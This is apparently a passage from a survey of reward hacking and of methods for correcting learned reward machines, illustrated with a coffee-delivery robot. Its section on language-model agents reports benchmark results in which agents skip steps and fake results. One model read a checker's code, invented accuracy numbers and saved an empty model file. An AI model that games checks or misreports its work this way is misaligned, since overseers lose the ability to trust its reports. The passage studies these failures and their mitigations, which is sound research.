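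Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Switching from full cups to empty ones is such a change, because it raises the sensor's discounted reward from 0.39 to 0.73 and lowers the intended reward to 0.

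"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that hackability is nearly unavoidable when the agent can choose any policy, including any stochastic one. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies as equal. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs exist. These results concern rewards without memory, but they also apply to two reward machines once the environment's state includes the states of both.

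A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, because the definition requires only that some harmful change of policy exists. If the only way from the rack to the office led past the coffee machine, and the machine filled the cup automatically, every delivered cup would be full. The sensor would then be accurate for everything the robot could do, but it could be inaccurate again if the robot moved to another floor plan.

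Refinement can therefore make a reward machine a more accurate model of the proxy but a worse model of the task. Here, it replaced the intended machine, which was wrong about the sensor but led the agent to produce full cups, with one that predicts every reward correctly but leads the agent to produce empty cups.

### Skipped steps in language-model agents

Agents based on language models also find ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, training a classifier and evaluating it. The agents used a command line, Python and files. Scripts recorded everything the agents did and recomputed the correct results where the agents had no access.

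One task closely resembles delivering an empty cup. The agent had to train a model and report its accuracy, but the visible checker tested only whether a model file existed and the report contained three numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty model file. It passed the visible check but failed the hidden one.

The table gives the share of runs with any kind of exploit for a selection of the models. The hard versions require more work, but offer the same shortcuts:

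| Model | Standard tasks | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most common exploit was skipping required steps or faking their results, which made up 31% of exploits. Thaman reports an average exploit rate of 6.5% across all models and tasks, so agents skipped or faked steps in roughly 2% of runs. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones.

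Exploits became much more common when a chain of tasks reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the scripts grade on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but only R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Thaman takes the difference in their exploit rates as strong evidence that such training is associated with more exploits, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

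These agents don't infer a reward machine or update their beliefs about the task between runs. R1-Zero found the flaw by reading the checker's code, whereas the coffee robot can only discover the sensor's flaw by chance, when it carries an empty cup into the office. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence about how often refinement succeeds or fails. But the error is the same kind as in the cup task, because the fault is in the check and not in the agent's model of it. An agent that learned a perfect reward machine for the visible checker would learn that an empty model file is enough to pass.

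Thaman added checks on individual steps, protected the files used for grading and restricted what the agents could read. These changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

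## What can take the place of the missing reward

If the environment's reward is missing or wrong, counterexamples to the hypothesis machine have to come from another source. A person can compare or rate things the robot might do, a demonstrator can try them out, or a program can check the robot's policy against a written rule. These methods catch different errors.

### Comparing label sequences

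People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on either. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, therefore replace the membership queries of L* with comparisons. Their learner, REMAP, shows the teacher two label sequences and asks which is better or whether they are equal. It keeps the table from L*, but with a variable in each cell instead of a reward:

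1. It sorts all the sequences in the table by asking for comparisons, much as a sorting program compares numbers.
2. Whenever the teacher calls two sequences equal, it merges their variables into one.
3. Once the table is closed and consistent, it reads off the machine's states and transitions, as L* does.
4. A constraint solver assigns each remaining variable a number from a list of possible rewards, in an order that respects the comparisons.
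5. It asks an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct reward.

In the coffee task, the teacher ranks the sequence "coffee, office" above "office" alone and ranks "coffee" and "office" as equal. This leaves two reward variables, one larger than the other. The solver has only one way to assign their values if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, but three ways if they are 0, 1 and 2, and no comparison can decide between those three. The exact values matter when the robot has to weigh a reward against a detour, and REMAP gets them only from the equivalence queries.

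REMAP's teacher must compare sequences by the reward for their last step, so it has to rank "coffee, office" above "coffee, office, office", where the second office visit earns nothing. A person judging whole runs would rank the two equally, since each delivers one coffee. REMAP would then learn a machine that outputs 1 at every step after a delivery. That mistake does little harm here, because the robot still has to deliver a coffee first.

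The teacher can judge sequences that the robot has never produced. A person can rank a mail delivery highly before the robot has ever found the mail, and can say that breaking a decoration is bad without anyone breaking one. In the cup task, the person would rank the sequence "cup, coffee, office" above "cup, office", so REMAP could learn the intended machine, which the faulty sensor's readings had ruled out.

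For a machine with n states and r possible rewards, REMAP makes at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries. It attaches rewards to states instead of transitions, so the coffee task needs a fourth state for the moment of delivery, and the limit is five equivalence queries. REMAP needs more comparisons than that. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments with exact equivalence queries, a table with N sequences took about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, while L* would make N membership queries. For 1,000 sequences, that is roughly 1,460 comparisons, or four hours of work at ten seconds each.

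Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from the office and crafting grids. With exact equivalence queries, it always learned the correct machine. But a program answered those queries by comparing the learned machine with the true one, and a teacher who has the true machine could give it to the agent directly. The simulated teachers also never contradicted themselves. If a person did, the solver might find no solution, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

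### What a sampled test guarantees

Nobody can check a machine on infinitely many sequences by hand. A common substitute for an equivalence query, which goes back to Angluin, is to draw random sequences and check the machine's prediction for each. If the teacher tolerates an error rate of ε and accepts a risk d of missing a larger one, the k-th equivalence query needs at least

m_k = (1/ε) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

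samples, rounded up. For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the first query takes 369 samples and each later one about 69 more. Five queries take 2,540.

The formula follows from a short calculation. A machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of sequences passes m independent checks with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With m_k samples, this bound is at most d/2^k. Over all queries, the risks add up to at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + … = d.

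Hsiung and colleagues ran this version of REMAP 100 times per task. As they increased the number of samples per query, the share of runs that ended with a correct machine approached 100%, and the reward lost to errors approached zero.

However, the guarantee covers only sequences from the distribution used in the test. Hsiung and colleagues draw a random length, five on average, and choose each label at random, which produces sequences very different from a trained robot's.

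For example, an office might have five rooms to inspect and therefore eight labels: one for each room, {coffee}, {office} and {}. A machine might be correct except that it predicts a false reward of 10 the first time the robot has visited all five rooms in order, whatever it does in between. The chance that a random sequence ends at exactly that moment is 1 in 972, or about 0.1%, well within the tolerated 1%. There is about a 68% chance that all 369 samples miss the error. But a robot trained on this machine makes the tour in every episode, because the predicted reward is larger than the reward of 1 for delivering coffee.

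This is the ratio c from Ross and Bagnell's bound. A policy that produces the affected sequences c times as often as the test does can raise the error rate from ε to cε. Taking more samples helps with this tour, but each additional room makes the error rarer in the test without making it rarer in the robot's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of training language models on people's judgements, describes the same gap, where a reward model may fit its data well but the optimised policy may still favour outputs that were rare or absent in the data.

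### Testing the robot's own behaviour

A better test for errors that overestimate reward uses the robot's own policy. As shown earlier, if the best policy under a machine actually earns the reward the machine predicts, any remaining overestimates do no harm.

Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test a policy in this way while a demonstrator teaches the task. L* generates sequences of subgoals as queries. The demonstrator carries out each sequence, checks whether the environment reports success, and then gives several demonstrations of each successful one. The learner uses these results to build an automaton, infer rewards and train a policy. If the policy succeeds too rarely, the learner searches simulated runs for one where the automaton and the environment give different results.

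In the hardest of three tasks, an aircraft had to fly over regions of types 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in that order, and any deviation meant failure. One intermediate automaton accepted the sequence 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, which fails at the second region. The learner found the correct automaton for each task in at most three rounds. On ten new maps, its policy completed the hardest task 96% of the time, compared with 11% for a learner that remembered only which types of region it had visited.

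This method replaces the rewards but, like ISA, still needs a success signal from the environment. In the cup task, that signal would come from the same faulty sensor. The demonstrator also has to carry out sequences that fail, which could mean breaking decorations. The learner stops once its policy succeeds often enough, so errors that don't affect that policy can remain in the automaton.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid trying things out for every judgement. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from random movements. It then uses the model to make up trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The learner retrains its reward model on the labels and makes up new trajectories. There are four kinds:

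- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward show the user what the agent would most like to exploit.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward add examples of danger, and they can also reveal good behaviour that the model underrates.
- Some trajectories produce the most disagreement among several reward models trained on the same labels.
- Others differ as much as possible from those the user has already labelled.

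For the any-visit machine, the first kind would show the robot stepping in and out of the office without coffee, so the user could refute the machine before the robot had moved. Reddy and colleagues' reward model scores single steps, so it couldn't represent the coffee task. For that task, the user would have to see the whole run, and the learner would have to infer a reward machine from the labels.

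One test of ReQueST used a navigation task in which the agent trained in the corner near the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. The baseline collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment and never encountered the trap. Its reward model wrongly extended the goal's reward to the area beyond it, and its agents never completed the task from the new starting point. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise all unsafe states, and its agent avoided the trap.

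Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that a learner confined to the training environment would fail, and they used the true reward function to simulate the users. Real users might struggle with some of the made-up trajectories. ReQueST can penalise trajectories that are unlikely under its environment model, but the right penalty depends on the task. Strictly realistic trajectories worked best in a car-racing game, while the navigation task needed unrealistic ones to show the trap. The random movements at the start can also do real damage, though the same environment model can be reused for many later tasks.

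A person who approves the plan that the machine rewards most may still not know that the machine omits a better one. For example, a plan to deliver coffee doesn't show that mail is worth more. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, presents a method for searching for such omissions. It learns a policy as an automaton, using a version of L* that uses preference queries. An audit stage then uses tree search to find deviations that the source of preferences ranks above the current policy. In the mail example, such a deviation would be the detour down the side corridor.

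PALS also checks the policy against written safety rules and corrects the source of preferences whenever the policy breaks one. Fishell and colleagues sketch a proof that PALS finds an optimal policy under modest assumptions about the game, and they demonstrate it on a taxi game. PALS learns a policy rather than a reward, so its results don't show how well this audit would correct a reward machine.

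### Retraining neural reward models

The largest body of evidence on refinement from human judgements concerns neural networks. Reddy and colleagues adapted their baseline from a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent optimises a learned reward model and people judge the behaviour that results. Language-model developers use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices:

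P(response A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. In the iterated version, people compare responses from the new policy, the reward model trains again on their choices, and the cycle repeats. If the policy has learned to exploit an error, people can rank the responses that exploit it lower, much as an observed reward of 0 refutes the any-visit machine.

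In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well this works over four rounds. A large reward model stood in for the people, and the policy trained on much smaller ones. After the first round, strong optimisation pushed the policy's score under the large model below zero. Later rounds prevented this and narrowed the gap between the policy's scores under the small and large models. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

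Two of their results match design choices in JIRP. Reward models did best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds, just as JIRP keeps every counterexample. Policies did best when each round started again from the original model, which resembles resetting the tables in JIRP. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from what it had learned under a faulty reward model, even after that model improved.

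Correction can also take several rounds to begin. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked a bias that human-feedback training amplifies. The bias grew as much in the second and third rounds as in the first, less in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, suppressing the bias had also reduced the gain in response quality.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether correcting known exploits is enough. They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. About 60% of replies eventually started with "Okay". In a second task, story writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

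Baldo and colleagues then collected about 15,000 pairs of replies, one with a known exploit and one without, and added them to the original 30,000 training pairs. The policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Like the sampled equivalence queries, average accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how the reward model will perform on the responses an optimised policy finds.

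No person judged the new pairs, so this wasn't a pure test of human correction. Baldo and colleagues chose the better reply in each pair partly by its score under the old reward model, so they may have passed on some of that model's errors.

Their own remedy, Dynalize, penalizes bad habits without changing the reward model. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A second model then subtracts a penalty from the score of every later response with that habit. With these penalties, the benchmark score stayed at 3.84 late in training. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but another grader found a similar advantage. Dynalize can penalize an exploit only after it appears in the responses.

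Retraining can make an error worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a policy whose outputs determine what its reward model learns next. Ordinary training ignores this influence on the future reward model, so the policy keeps producing outputs that exploit the model's blind spots, and the resulting data can reinforce those blind spots. In small experiments, this happened most readily when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They add a penalty based on the ignored influence, which prevented the collapse in simulations and in training a small language model. Their theory assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit to its data, which neural networks generally don't have.

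Neural reward models lack the properties behind JIRP's guarantee. A neural network can still get a comparison wrong after training on it, and correcting one exploit can leave countless others. Reward machines learned from human answers could keep JIRP's stricter rules, but only if the answers were consistent and the labels covered everything people cared about.

### Checking against written rules

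A computer can supply counterexamples on its own if someone has written down what must not happen. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) combines such a rule with an expert's demonstrations. In its example, an agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid with some unsafe cells. All 10,000 demonstrations avoided these cells, so the learner had no evidence that they were bad. Its policy had an 82.6% probability of entering one within 64 steps.

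The CEGAL algorithm passes each learned policy to a model checker along with a rule, such as a 20% limit on the probability of entering an unsafe cell. One unsafe run doesn't refute such a rule, so the counterexample is a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights ω. Let μ be the discounted feature totals that a policy or a set of runs collects. CEGAL chooses ω to make the smallest value of

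k · ω·(μ_expert − μ_policy) + (1 − k) · ω·(μ_safe − μ_counterexample)

as large as possible. The first term favours the expert over the policies found so far, and the second favours safe policies over the counterexamples. When a policy fails the check, CEGAL lowers k to give safety more weight. With a limit of 20%, the policy's probability of entering an unsafe cell fell to 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it fell to 4.2%.

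A strict rule can cost a lot of performance. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps without letting the pole lean too far near the edges:

| Limit on the probability of a violation | Probability found by the checker | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| safest policy the checker could find | 0.0% | 8 |

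The safest policy lets the pole fall. CEGAL has to start from a safe policy like this one. Zhou and Li prove that the policy it ends with satisfies the rule and matches the expert at least as well as the starting policy does.

The proof applies to the checker's model of the environment. For the pole, Zhou and Li built that model from sampled data, so its errors could hide real violations. But where the model is accurate, the checker covers all possible runs, including ones a person might never think to ask about. It would also find, without a trial run, that a robot trained on the any-visit machine breaks the rule "never enter the office without coffee".

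A model checker can't discover a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the rule is "never enter the office without a cup", a robot that brings empty cups passes every check.

### What the judge cannot see

Even a person who wants full cups may not be able to tell from the labels when a cup is empty. Suppose the label {coffee} means that the robot has reached the coffee machine, and the cup takes three more moves to fill. A robot that leaves immediately and a robot that waits both produce the sequence cup, coffee, office. Waiting adds empty labels, but walking can add them too, so they don't show whether the robot waited. The person approves the sequence because they assume the cup is full.

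If the reward machine ignores empty labels, it predicts the same reward for both runs, but a robot that leaves immediately collects it three moves earlier. With the distances from the cup task and γ = 0.9, leaving immediately is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and waiting is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, so the robot learns not to wait. No answer contradicts the machine, because the person gives the same answer for both runs.

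What it would take to catch this error depends on the kind of check:

| Source of counterexamples | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A person compares label sequences | a label for a full cup |
| A person watches planned runs | images that show the inside of the cup, and an environment model that predicts how it fills |
| A demonstrator tries sequences out | a success signal that depends on what is in the cup |
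| A language model reads records of runs and writes penalties | a record of how full the cup was |
| A model checker tests a rule | a rule about full cups, and an environment model that tracks the filling |

More feedback of the same kind can remove only the shortcuts that the person sees, such as arriving without a cup, and the robot then turns to whichever remaining shortcut earns the most reward. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training measurements for language models don't reveal such failures either. The reward rises as intended and the policy stays within its permitted distance from the original model, while the quality of its responses may already be falling. Developers notice only when they run a separate evaluation that measures quality differently. In the office, someone would have to look inside the cups from time to time and add a label for a full one.
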